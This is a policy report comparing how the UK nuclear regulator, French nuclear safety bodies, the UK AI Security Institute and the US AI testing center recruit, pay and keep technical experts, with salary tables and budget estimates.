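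The number of fields in which ONR was making a special effort to recruit also fell, BEIS found, from ten in 2016 to three by 2022. The remaining three were cyber security, business intelligence and IT. None of them is a nuclear specialty, and employers throughout the economy wanted the same people.

The change of legal status probably explains only part of the improvement. Leftly reported in a 2014 newspaper column, *The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going*, that 60 percent of the regulator's 220 technical staff were over 57 in 2011. By the time the column appeared, just before ONR left the civil service, the share had fallen to 40 percent. Retirements must account for some of the fall, but the regulator had also been hiring, and it was already paying relatively junior inspectors a starting salary of £65,000.

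ONR was then lucky to recruit in a weak market. Toshiba abandoned its plan for a reactor at Moorside in 2018, and Hitachi suspended work at Wylfa in 2019. Hinkley Point C went ahead and needed thousands of people, but companies never built most of the other reactors that had worried Stone. If they had, ONR's salaries might have looked less generous.

Inspectors also stayed for reasons other than pay. ONR estimated that its frontline inspectors stayed for more than 20 years on average, including time at its predecessor bodies. Many people in the industry regard the job as the high point of a career. An inspector with 20 years' service in 2022 had joined long before ONR could set its own salaries.

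ONR's turnover seems to have risen after the pandemic and then held steady. BEIS reported 20 or so departures a year, about 3 percent of the staff. By October 2022 the rate was just over 6 percent, and in 2025/26 it was 6.1 percent, slightly lower than the year before. That is below the NRC's 7.4 percent in fiscal 2023, before its recent losses. ONR said the 2025/26 departures did not worry it, though its average staff fell from 668 to 658 full-time posts that year.

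Leaving the civil service also cost money, because HSE had supplied most of ONR's finance, personnel and computer services, and ONR started with very few people of its own to do that work. By late 2021 it had 230 corporate and support staff, more than a third of its workforce. The industry's fees pay for them as well as for the inspectors.

### ONR's own pay bands

ONR sorts most of its staff into six pay bands. It can adjust the bands without asking a ministry, but anyone who reaches the top of a band has to wait for a promotion or the annual raise, like an American official at the top of the General Schedule. The BEIS review warned that up to 80 percent of employees could be at the top of their bands within five years. Few people had left because of this yet, and since ONR already paid more than its competitors, another large raise would have been hard to justify.

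ONR was slow to address its shortage of cyber security inspectors, even where it had the power to act. In December 2018 it introduced an allowance for them. Inspectors who accepted it normally agreed to stay for 24 months and had to repay the money if they resigned early. ONR wanted a team of 19, but three cyber inspectors resigned in 2021, all of them on the allowance, according to an internal ONR paper (2022).

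The allowance was worth about £14,000 in Band 3, where most of the resignations occurred, and about £8,500 in the band above. But departing staff often said they could not count on it when planning their finances. It was a temporary payment outside their permanent salary, and ONR had to keep deciding whether to extend it.

The accountancy firm PwC had recommended in 2019 that ONR consider making the allowance part of basic pay. ONR preferred to wait for a wider review of pay and grading, which the pandemic then delayed. In October 2022 the internal paper proposed paying the allowance at the same rate for another 12 months. It rejected a 4.5 percent increase because ONR and its unions had agreed not to raise fixed allowances that year. ONR was still spending money on a pay and grading review in 2025/26.

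A civil service department might have needed the Treasury's permission to fix this problem. ONR had left the civil service pay system, so its obstacles were mostly its own plans and its agreements with unions. It also had to persuade its staff that their pay was fair. The unions had a legitimate interest in the outcome, because a large permanent raise for cyber inspectors would have meant paying colleagues in the same band quite different salaries.

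ONR has also recruited people from outside the nuclear industry. Its recruitment page, *Nuclear safety inspectors*, invites engineers from other fields to apply, and ONR pays them on a separate salary range while they train. ONR has also created associate inspector posts and a degree apprenticeship. These routes take longer to produce an inspector, but they add to the number of nuclear experts in Britain, whereas offering a high salary to an engineer at EDF or Sellafield mostly moves an existing expert to the regulator.

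### Other British regulators

ONR's salaries attract some engineers and scientists from other regulators. HSE still employs specialists in radiation and workplace safety, and the Environment Agency controls radioactive discharges. ONR could pay much more than either for similar work, and people interviewed for the BEIS review said this made it harder for both to recruit and keep staff. The Environment Agency obtained a better pay deal. HSE, which still had to follow public sector pay rules, paid up to 37 percent less.

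In 2025, a UK government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton examined nuclear regulation as a whole. It reported in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that several regulators paid too little to attract the experts they needed. It named the Environment Agency, the wildlife agency Natural England and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which is part of the Ministry of Defence. The taskforce criticised ONR in other ways but did not name it among the regulators that paid too little, which is good evidence that ONR's pay freedom had worked.

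According to the taskforce, low pay at a regulator costs more than it saves. A regulator with too few experts takes longer to decide and asks for extra precautions, and the developer pays for both. An official who can't judge whether a risk matters may well ask for another study. But pay is unlikely to be the main reason for excessive caution. Ministers accused the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which pays well, of setting a target for public radiation doses so low that it led to expensive safety measures with no health benefit.

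The taskforce wanted regulators to have the flexibility to improve pay for technical jobs. Prospect agreed, but noted in *Time to stop talking and start acting* that earlier government reports had made the same point.

Competition for nuclear engineers is also about to increase. The industry employs about 96,000 people in Britain and expects to need 120,000 by the early 2030s. The taskforce estimated that employers would have to recruit about 40,000 people in five years, allowing for retirements and other departures.

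In March 2026 the government accepted the recommendation on pay. Its paper *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised better terms for highly specialized staff at the Environment Agency, Natural England and ONR, and a plan for introducing them by the summer. The paper also said the government would let ONR keep surplus income, within limits, to build up its expertise. At present ONR sometimes has to borrow from the government to cover its running costs, and BEIS found that the loans could arrive late.

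The raises depend on "substantial cultural change programmes" at the regulators. Ministers reasonably do not want to pay more and get the same delays. But the condition gives them influence over pay that they did not have when ONR set ordinary salaries alone, and they want a culture that helps to build reactors faster. In August 2026 the government also moved supervision of ONR from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department, which promotes nuclear power. The 2022 review had said that keeping supervision separate from promotion protected ONR's independence. Ministers still have no say in individual safety decisions, but inspectors may reasonably wonder whether a strict decision could count against their regulator when it next asks for money.

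Pay will also complicate the government's plan to merge the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into ONR. Military and civilian inspectors would work for the same employer, and the taskforce found that the military inspectors were underpaid. Matching ONR's salaries would probably help to recruit military inspectors, but civilian power companies could fairly object to covering the extra cost of inspecting submarines.

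### Two French bodies with different employment terms

Until the end of 2024, France divided nuclear oversight between two organizations. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) inspected plants and made the decisions. The Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), a technical support organization, did much of the safety analysis and research that ASN based its decisions on. IRSN had about 1,700 employees, more than three times as many as ASN. In 2024 it delivered 399 pieces of work to ASN, including 179 formal expert opinions, according to slides by ASNR (2025), the authority that replaced both.

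Most of ASN's staff were civil servants. Many belonged to the state's engineering corps, whose members usually spend a few years in one job and then move to another part of government. This gave ASN a steady supply of good engineers, but many left just as they had learned the work. Staff received bonuses on top of basic salaries set by a national scale. A French civil servant's main pension depends on basic salary and leaves out most bonuses, so a bonus large enough to match an industry salary would add little to the pension.

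IRSN hired its experts on private-law contracts, as a company would, and negotiated pay with its unions. It could recruit a specialist in reactor fuel directly and offer a salary based on that person's experience. But most of its money came from the state. Parliament capped its staff numbers in the annual budget, and officials from several ministries reviewed pay increases at public establishments of this kind. IRSN managers could decide how to divide the money for raises but had much less control over the total.

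The biggest competitor for these engineers was EDF, the company that runs all of France's nuclear power plants. Its employment terms, which apply across the electricity and gas industry, include very cheap electricity and, for employees hired before September 2023, a special pension. Comparing salaries alone would therefore understate what an EDF engineer would give up by joining IRSN or ASN. The French state has owned all of EDF since 2023, so it now funds the regulator and owns the company most likely to recruit the regulator's experts.

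Competition grew after President Macron announced plans in 2022 for at least six new reactors. The French nuclear industry expects to recruit about 100,000 people over ten years. ASNR's *ASN Report on the state of nuclear safety and radiation protection* for 2024 described an "extreme competition for resources" in the field.

Before the merger, the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, argued in a report that ASN and IRSN both urgently needed more staff, more money and measures to make their jobs more attractive. If private-law contracts had been enough to solve the problem, IRSN should have needed much less help than ASN.

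### The merger and its effect on staff

In February 2023 the French government announced that it would move IRSN's experts into ASN. It wanted a single body that could review new and aging reactors more quickly, without two teams going over the same questions. IRSN staff went on strike. They feared that experts would find it harder to give unwelcome advice if they worked for the people making the decisions, and that IRSN's research would suffer. They also worried about their contracts, and unions warned that experts would leave for industry while the plan remained unsettled. Deputies rejected the merger that spring, but the government introduced a separate bill, which became law in May 2024.

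The Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) began work on January 1, 2025, with about 2,000 people. Some IRSN staff did not join it. According to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the law sent experts on military nuclear safety to the armed forces ministry and some other employees to the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), a public research body, and both transfers required government decrees. These people still worked for the state, but the new authority could not assign them to its reviews.

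ASNR now employs civil servants, public-sector contract staff and former IRSN employees on private-law contracts. Two engineers could share an office and review the same cooling system on quite different terms, and both would soon learn of any noticeable difference in pay. A civil servant is very hard to dismiss and can transfer to a ministry at the same grade. A former IRSN employee has a salary set under a collective agreement, belongs to the private-sector pension system and cannot move to a ministry in the same way.

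The two groups also had separate staff representatives, and ASNR set up a joint body for them in the first half of 2025, according to its summary of its first year. The merger created a great deal of extra work, particularly for the personnel and finance departments. *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the authority's managers put a first organization and set of powers in place from January 2, and that the support teams then had to reorganize themselves while setting up everyone else's services. ONR had similar trouble when it left HSE, although ASNR had the advantage of inheriting two sets of administrators.

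By July 2025 ASNR had 325 inspectors and around 100 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Its 2025 budget, including its own earnings, was €380 million, or about €190,000 per employee. The budget covers laboratories and research equipment as well as salaries, so the per-employee figure does not indicate what an expert there earns.

Parliament knew that the merger alone would not make the jobs more attractive. The head of parliament's technology assessment office told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that the 2024 law required ASNR to estimate by July 1, 2025 the people, equipment and money it would need over the next five years, and to say what it would take to make its terms of employment competitive. But the law did not guarantee that parliament would provide the money.

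ASNR then opened without a budget for its first year, because Parliament had brought down the government in December 2024 before passing one. An emergency law kept existing public services running until February. The technology assessment office was worried enough about the effects to question ASNR's president, according to another record from the Assemblée nationale. ASNR needed to reassure 2,000 people about their pay but did not yet know how much it could spend.

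ONR could raise salaries because it charged the industry for its work. ASNR depends much more on the national budget, where raises for nuclear experts compete with spending on schools and hospitals. IRSN's private-law contracts gave it more choice over whom to pay, but the state still limited its total pay and staff.

Employing people on different kinds of contract may also create new pressure to raise pay. Suppose ASNR found that 400 civil servants earned €5,000 a year less than colleagues on private contracts for comparable work. Closing the gap would cost €2 million a year before payroll charges, about half a percent of its 2025 budget. ASNR could probably afford that, but it cannot change the national salary scale for its civil servants. It would have to pay them bonuses that hardly count toward their main pensions, or persuade them to move to private contracts and give up some of the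 security of a civil service career.

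## The UK AI Security Institute: doubling salaries with an allowance

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can earn up to £145,000 while remaining civil servants. That is close to the most that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) pays anyone below its chief executive, and nuclear inspectors had to leave the civil service before ONR could set its own salaries.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023. Its staff test advanced AI models, often before release, to find out whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that companies share their models voluntarily and that the institute cannot compel them to do so without new legislation. A company has little reason to share an unreleased model with officials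 who don't understand it, so the institute needed experienced AI researchers from the start.

### A civil service salary with an allowance on top

Technical staff at the AI Security Institute get a base salary in line with ordinary civil service grades, plus a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is part of their regular pay and they can spend it however they like, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. At the top level in one of its job adverts, *Cyber Security researcher*, an allowance of £76,230 more than doubled the base salary of £68,770, bringing the total to £145,000.

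AISI has paid people this way since it opened. One of its first adverts, described in The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, offered a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of up to £135,000. The table below compares two later sets of adverts. The first dates from between February 2025, when the institute took its present name, and the first half of 2026. The second comes from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice on its job board in autumn 2026.

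| Level | Total in both sets | Base + allowance, 2025 to early 2026 | Base + allowance, autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 + £29,280–£39,280 | £39,850 + £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 + £42,505–£52,505 | £47,355 + £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 + £49,195–£59,195 | £61,620 + £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 + £56,230–£66,230 | £74,605 + £50,395–£60,395 |
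| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 + £76,230 | £74,605 + £70,395 |

Base salaries rose by 8 to 12 percent between the two sets, presumably because of civil service raises, and AISI cut the allowances by exactly the same amounts. A new recruit therefore took home no more than before. The top total is only about 7 percent higher than in 2023, and prices have probably risen by more.

The change improved pensions slightly, because the employer's contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary. At Level 7, the contribution is now about £21,600 a year, up from £19,900. It would be about £42,000 if the allowance counted too. Each year of work adds 2.32 percent of pensionable pay to a civil servant's annual pension, so a year at Level 7 adds roughly £1,730, compared with £3,360 if the allowance counted.

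Applicants could easily misunderstand how the pension contribution is calculated. Another advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, offered a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97 percent of the whole package. On the base salary alone, it would have been about £12,300. The department's standard recruitment form probably applied the percentage to the full £85,000.

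Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, which is typical of Grade 6. To pay someone £145,000 through grades alone, the institute would have to appoint them as a director, who normally runs a large group of officials. The British government also has a standard pay framework for digital and data specialists, but AISI advertises these jobs as outside it because they require deep expertise in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

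Staff who depend on an allowance stand to lose more if the government changes its mind about paying it. At AISI, the allowance makes up nearly half of a senior researcher's pay. ONR's cyber security inspectors disliked relying on a much smaller one.

### Hiring without open competition

British law normally requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule and can grant exceptions. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the researchers it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

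The law allows an exception when the needs of the civil service justify it, or when the exception lets people take part in a government employment scheme. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), relied on the first ground. It told the commission that the team had an urgent goal and that the skills could not be found elsewhere in government.

The commission then piloted "Class Approvals", which let AISI recruit a small number of people without open competition, as long as the jobs were of an agreed type and candidates passed technical and behavioral interviews. AISI had to report regularly on how it used the approvals, and the commission monitored whether it kept to the conditions. Once satisfied, the commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use.

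The commission has not said how many people AISI hired this way, or how large the department's allowance of exceptions became. It publishes the exceptions it approves only at Pay Band 2 and above, which covers directors and their superiors. Most AISI researchers have base salaries below Senior Civil Service level, so their appointments would not appear.

The number matters because frontier AI is a small field where many researchers know each other. A manager who can skip open competition can recruit a former colleague without finding out whether someone better would have applied, even if interviews test whether the colleague can do the job. That risk may be worth taking when only a few hundred people in the world have the right experience and most of them don't read civil service job adverts.

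AISI also hires through open competition. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. AISI has not published how long the process takes, but it would be hard to fit into a week.

By January 2026 the commission had extended Class Approvals to other organizations, which it did not name. It seems to have judged the pilot a success because AISI recruited the specialists it wanted and followed the conditions. Kate Owen, the commission's chief executive, said the approach did not mean lowering standards. The commission offered no evidence on how the recruits performed or how long they stayed, so other organizations are adopting a method that has been shown only to help with recruitment.

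### Who came

AISI recruited well while other governments struggled to. Reuters reported in 2024 that Italy's data protection agency had tried to hire four AI experts after its dispute over ChatGPT, and that a dozen candidates had dropped out over pay and other issues. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Reuters that the institute had already hired people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from those companies. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director and later chief scientist. The institute also hired Chris Summerfield, a research director with experience at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and took its interim director, Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break through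 models' safeguards, joined after attending Harvard rather than from a senior job and was 25 in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

The institute had a little over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and now has more than 100. The Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100, but that figure probably leaves out many policy and operations staff.

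Money does not seem to have limited AISI's growth. By May 2026 the government had committed £360 million to it, while its American counterpart expected about $10 million for the year. In October ministers promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Doubling the salaries of 100 people paid £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million for a year before pensions and payroll taxes, about an eighth of the new money. AISI would still pay far less than the AI companies, and ministers would have to justify to the rest of the civil service paying £290,000 to a researcher on a Grade 6 base salary.

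### Access, computing power and influence

AISI advertises benefits other than pay. Staff get early access to unreleased models from several companies, plenty of computing power, and the freedom to pursue research without having to turn it into a product. They can publish some of their work and have direct contact with the Prime Minister's office.

Access to models is probably the most unusual of these, since university researchers normally have to wait until a model is on sale. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, which the company had held back because it was so good at finding security flaws. AISI published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model.

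But this benefit depends on decisions AISI does not control. In September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and it took 17 days to restore access. A long interruption would harm recruitment as well as testing, because researchers would lose one of their main reasons for accepting lower pay. The access is also incomplete. The Times reported that companies do not tell AISI researchers how they create and train their best models, which a company's own employees might see every day.

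Irving came to think that he had overestimated the advantage of working inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, an essay he wrote when he left in 2026, he says he joined the institute expecting to give up technical safety research and advise on policy. He found much more useful work to do outside the companies than he had expected, partly because their own safety teams tend to pursue a narrow set of ideas. Some research does need a company's full access, such as experiments that train the largest models or examine their inner workings.

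AISI's staff do seem to have influence. Within days of arriving, Irving was helping to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises that AI companies made in 2024. In late November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI, and he asked them to publish the letter. He also called for international guardrails on AI and offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A researcher's findings can reach the head of government within days, which a much better paid job at an AI company may not offer.

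This influence creates more work for AISI's small staff. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against spreading them too thinly, such as by having AISI fund other people's research or lead the use of AI in public services.

### Vetting and nationality

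AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but security vetting limits what some of them can do. Everyone must pass a criminal record check and basic security screening. Some jobs require nothing more, but adverts for technical posts state a strong preference for people who could pass a Counter Terrorism Check. That check and the next level up, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years.

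These rules work poorly for short stays. An American researcher who moved to London to join AISI for two years might become eligible for Security Clearance just as the job ended. Until then, the institute would have to keep that person off some classified work, even though a researcher who knows how AI companies build their models could be especially useful there.

The research scientist advert with the misleading pension figure also said that DSIT could not sponsor visas for the post, and it listed the usual civil service nationality rules. Either the job was an exception to AISI's general policy or the department had again pasted in its standard text. A foreign researcher who read the advert would reasonably have decided not to apply.

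### Leadership changes and missing figures

In 2026 AISI lost several of the people who had built it. Irving left after about two years to return to California for family reasons and start a non-profit research group, though he planned to stay on as an adviser. Leung gave up her full-time job at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's part-time vice-chair and took a visiting post at Stanford University. Beaumont had been only an interim director, and by November the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

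Neither Irving nor Leung left for an AI company, and higher pay might not have kept either of them. AI companies do recruit people close to AISI. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, accepted a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of a public research funder. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. But there is no public count of how many AISI researchers have moved to the companies whose models they tested.

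AISI does not appear to have published a turnover rate or a vacancy rate either. The closest substitute is its job board, which had eight listings in autumn 2026. At least four of them, including one for research directors, were invitations to express interest rather than specific vacancies. Eight listings is a small number for an institute with more than 100 technical staff, but it may understate the vacancies, because one listing can lead to several hires and AISI can use its exceptions to fill jobs without advertising them. The figures that would show whether the allowance works, such as how many people decline offers and how long recruits stay, are either unpublished or uncollected.

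### Whether the mission makes up for the pay

Hogarth argued in 2024 that the experts joining AISI wanted more than a high salary and came to help make AI models safe. There is good evidence that this was true of those who joined. The Times reported that many had turned down packages worth millions, and Irving called AISI his favorite job so far. Including the pension contribution, the average employee of OpenAI's British subsidiary cost about fourteen times as much in 2025 as a Level 7 researcher at AISI does now, so a £70,000 allowance could not have competed by itself.

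This evidence comes only from people who accepted jobs at AISI, so it leaves out any researcher who believed in its work but turned it down because of a mortgage or unvested shares. Some people can afford to accept much more easily than others. A 25-year-old may have few expenses and can expect the job to help with later ones, since experience testing the best models for the government looks good to employers. Someone who has already made a fortune from company shares can also take a lower salary. The choice is probably hardest for experienced researchers in their thirties and forties who have children to support and a large share award still to vest, and AISI needs those people to lead its teams.

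Conflict-of-interest rules can add to the financial cost of joining government. Hogarth, a technology investor, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. He told the Times that the decision had been "expensive" but right, and that he too had a mortgage. Few governments could recruit enough people willing to do the same.

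Some AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave. The cyber security advert asked applicants to stay for at least 24 months. If 100 researchers stay for three years on average, AISI has to hire about 33 new ones every year to stay the same size. At ONR's turnover rate of 6.1 percent, it would need about six.

Short stays have some advantages in AI that they would not have in nuclear inspection. A researcher's knowledge of how an AI company trains its models can be out of date within a year or two, while an inspector learns about a plant that may run for sixty years. A steady flow of recruits from the companies keeps AISI's knowledge up to date. But it also means that people are testing the models of companies where they expect to need a job. Nobody has shown that this has softened a finding, but the temptation to soften one would be stronger for someone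 with six months left at AISI than for a career official.

AISI itself doesn't act as if the mission were enough. In 2026 it advertised for someone to work on senior pay, the technical allowance and retention, which the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* describes as top priorities for its director and chief technology officer. The person would draw up "non-standard" ways of rewarding staff and prepare the case for individual senior salaries. One measure of success was "improved clarity and momentum" on senior pay and the allowance, so progress had presumably been slow. (The job itself paid £44,620, less than a third of what AISI pays a top researcher.)

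The mission has been enough to build a team of about 100, which few people expected in 2023. It worked best when combined with a salary that let recruits live comfortably in London, since even an idealistic researcher might have refused the £68,770 base. It is less certain that the mission can sustain the team, because AISI is only three years old and recruits who planned to stay for two or three years may just be starting to look for other jobs.

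### The plan to make AISI independent

The Labour government elected in 2024 planned to take AISI out of its department. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told AI companies that a forthcoming AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length government body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Depending on the law's wording, it might then have been able to set its own salaries, as ONR does. The government does not appear to have revived the plan in 2026.

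Instead, Burnham abolished DSIT that July in a reorganization of government. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department still had no new home. The minister for AI now works across the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. At the end of November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

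The change could affect recruitment, because DSIT held the visa license and the quota of exceptions from open competition. Ministers can transfer both to another department, and they have good reason to while the Prime Minister is relying on AISI's advice. But an institute inside a department has to renegotiate such arrangements whenever a government reorganizes, and its researchers have to trust that new officials will keep paying an allowance worth nearly half their salary.

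Independence would not by itself give AISI more to spend. ONR can charge nuclear companies for its inspections, while AISI has no legal power to charge anyone and depends on the Treasury for money. An independent AISI could also lose some of the closeness to ministers that attracts people now. Irving wrote that he had joined specifically because AISI was part of the government, and that officials had given it more freedom as it produced results.

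## The US AI testing center: small budget, federal pay limits and lost leaders

AISI's American counterpart does much the same work with about a third of the staff. In November 2023, the month Britain launched AISI, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory best known for measurement standards. The US institute's researchers, like AISI's, test models that companies share voluntarily. They also write voluntary guidelines for securing AI systems.

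The institute recruited some well-known researchers. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making models behave as their developers intend, became its head of AI safety in 2024 and still held that job in July 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that month, reports that many people consider the institute's technical staff among the best in Washington. The institute hired them under federal pay limits, for a small fraction of what AI companies pay.

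### New names and short-lived directors

The institute was 15 months old when the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. Agencies can dismiss these employees more easily than others, and a new institute has many of them. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer, and the institute survived.

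In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security risks and foreign models. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks the following month. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

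The center lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who lasted four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration forced him out because of his ties to Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. Transformer reported that the White House intervened to remove him.

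Burns had the kind of experience a testing center needs most. AISI's research leaders came from similar jobs at AI companies. But an Anthropic researcher considering the American center now has to weigh the risk of giving up a job and unvested shares, then losing the new job within a week. Researchers at other companies might worry too, since an administration can come into conflict with any AI company.

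His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the center still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it along with the rest of NIST.

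The center also lost its freedom to publish. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that the center had warned businesses in earlier reports about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

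Some results should be kept secret, since a detailed report on models' hacking skills could help an attacker choose which model to use. But the halt in publishing took away one of the main attractions of the job. Many researchers build their reputations on published work, and someone who spends two years on tests whose results nobody outside government can read has less to show the next employer.

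In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The three, about a tenth of the center's staff of about 30, would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

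ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former government officials as saying that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked, while others thought that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. Reporting to the White House need not deter recruits, since AISI's staff see their direct contact with the Prime Minister's office as an advantage of the job. Recruits would probably be warier of an administration that had just dismissed a director over his previous employer.

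### What the jobs pay and who can apply

In December 2025 the center advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The lower figure was the starting salary for a GS-13 employee in Washington that year, and the higher one was the ceiling on General Schedule pay. NIST groups the usual grades into broad pay bands, so it can start a strong recruit near the top of a band without a wait for yearly step increases. But its ordinary bands have the same ceiling, which rose to $197,200 in January 2026.

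NIST can also skip some of the usual selection steps. ExecutiveGov (2019) reported that NIST had obtained expanded direct hire authority for scientific and engineering jobs in its top three pay bands because of a critical shortage of candidates. These include the bands the center needs for experienced researchers.

Candidates for the December job had to apply through the government's recruitment website, and NIST would read only the first two pages of a résumé. To get credit for relevant experience, they had to list the dates of each job and the hours they worked. The center also had a form for people interested in working there, but filling it in did not count as an application. An AI researcher who sent the usual academic CV, with several pages of publications, might have left out information NIST needed or put it after the second page.

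Unlike most technical recruits at AISI, applicants also had to be citizens. Citizenship makes it easier to get the clearances needed for classified work, but the rule excludes many researchers at American AI companies and universities. Staff must normally work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office lets people leave nearby AI companies for the center without moving across the country.

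As of September 30, 2026, the center was not hiring for any permanent jobs. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, working on subjects such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents, and marks all six as not hiring. The only opening was a research associateship program run through the National Academies, which one team offered twice a year.

### A budget for about 30 people

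Published figures for the center's budget differ because some leave out a temporary loan. ABC News gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress provides. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Its figure includes half of a $10 million loan that the center received over fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for improving government technology. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so the center's budget has probably returned to about $10 million unless the center has found other money.

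The loan also explains why comparisons with AISI vary. ABC News puts the center's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much. The two sources roughly agree about the British budget, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. AISI has a little over 100 technical employees, so if the comparison covers only them, the American center has about 30.

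IFP estimated that a basic version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do all of its tasks under the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. It spoke to people at organizations that test AI models, compared its staffing estimates with AISI's, and assumed that each employee would earn $195,200, the General Schedule ceiling in 2025. Benefits and other costs brought the cost per employee to about $350,000. IFP then added 10 percent for overhead, and on top of that 10 percent for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing power.

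On these assumptions, the center needs about $456,000 a year per employee, including a share of computing and contract costs. The table shows how many people different budgets would support at that rate.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | Congress's usual funding | 22 |
| $15 million | Fiscal 2026, with the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
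| $27 million | The President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of full need | 184 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 219 |

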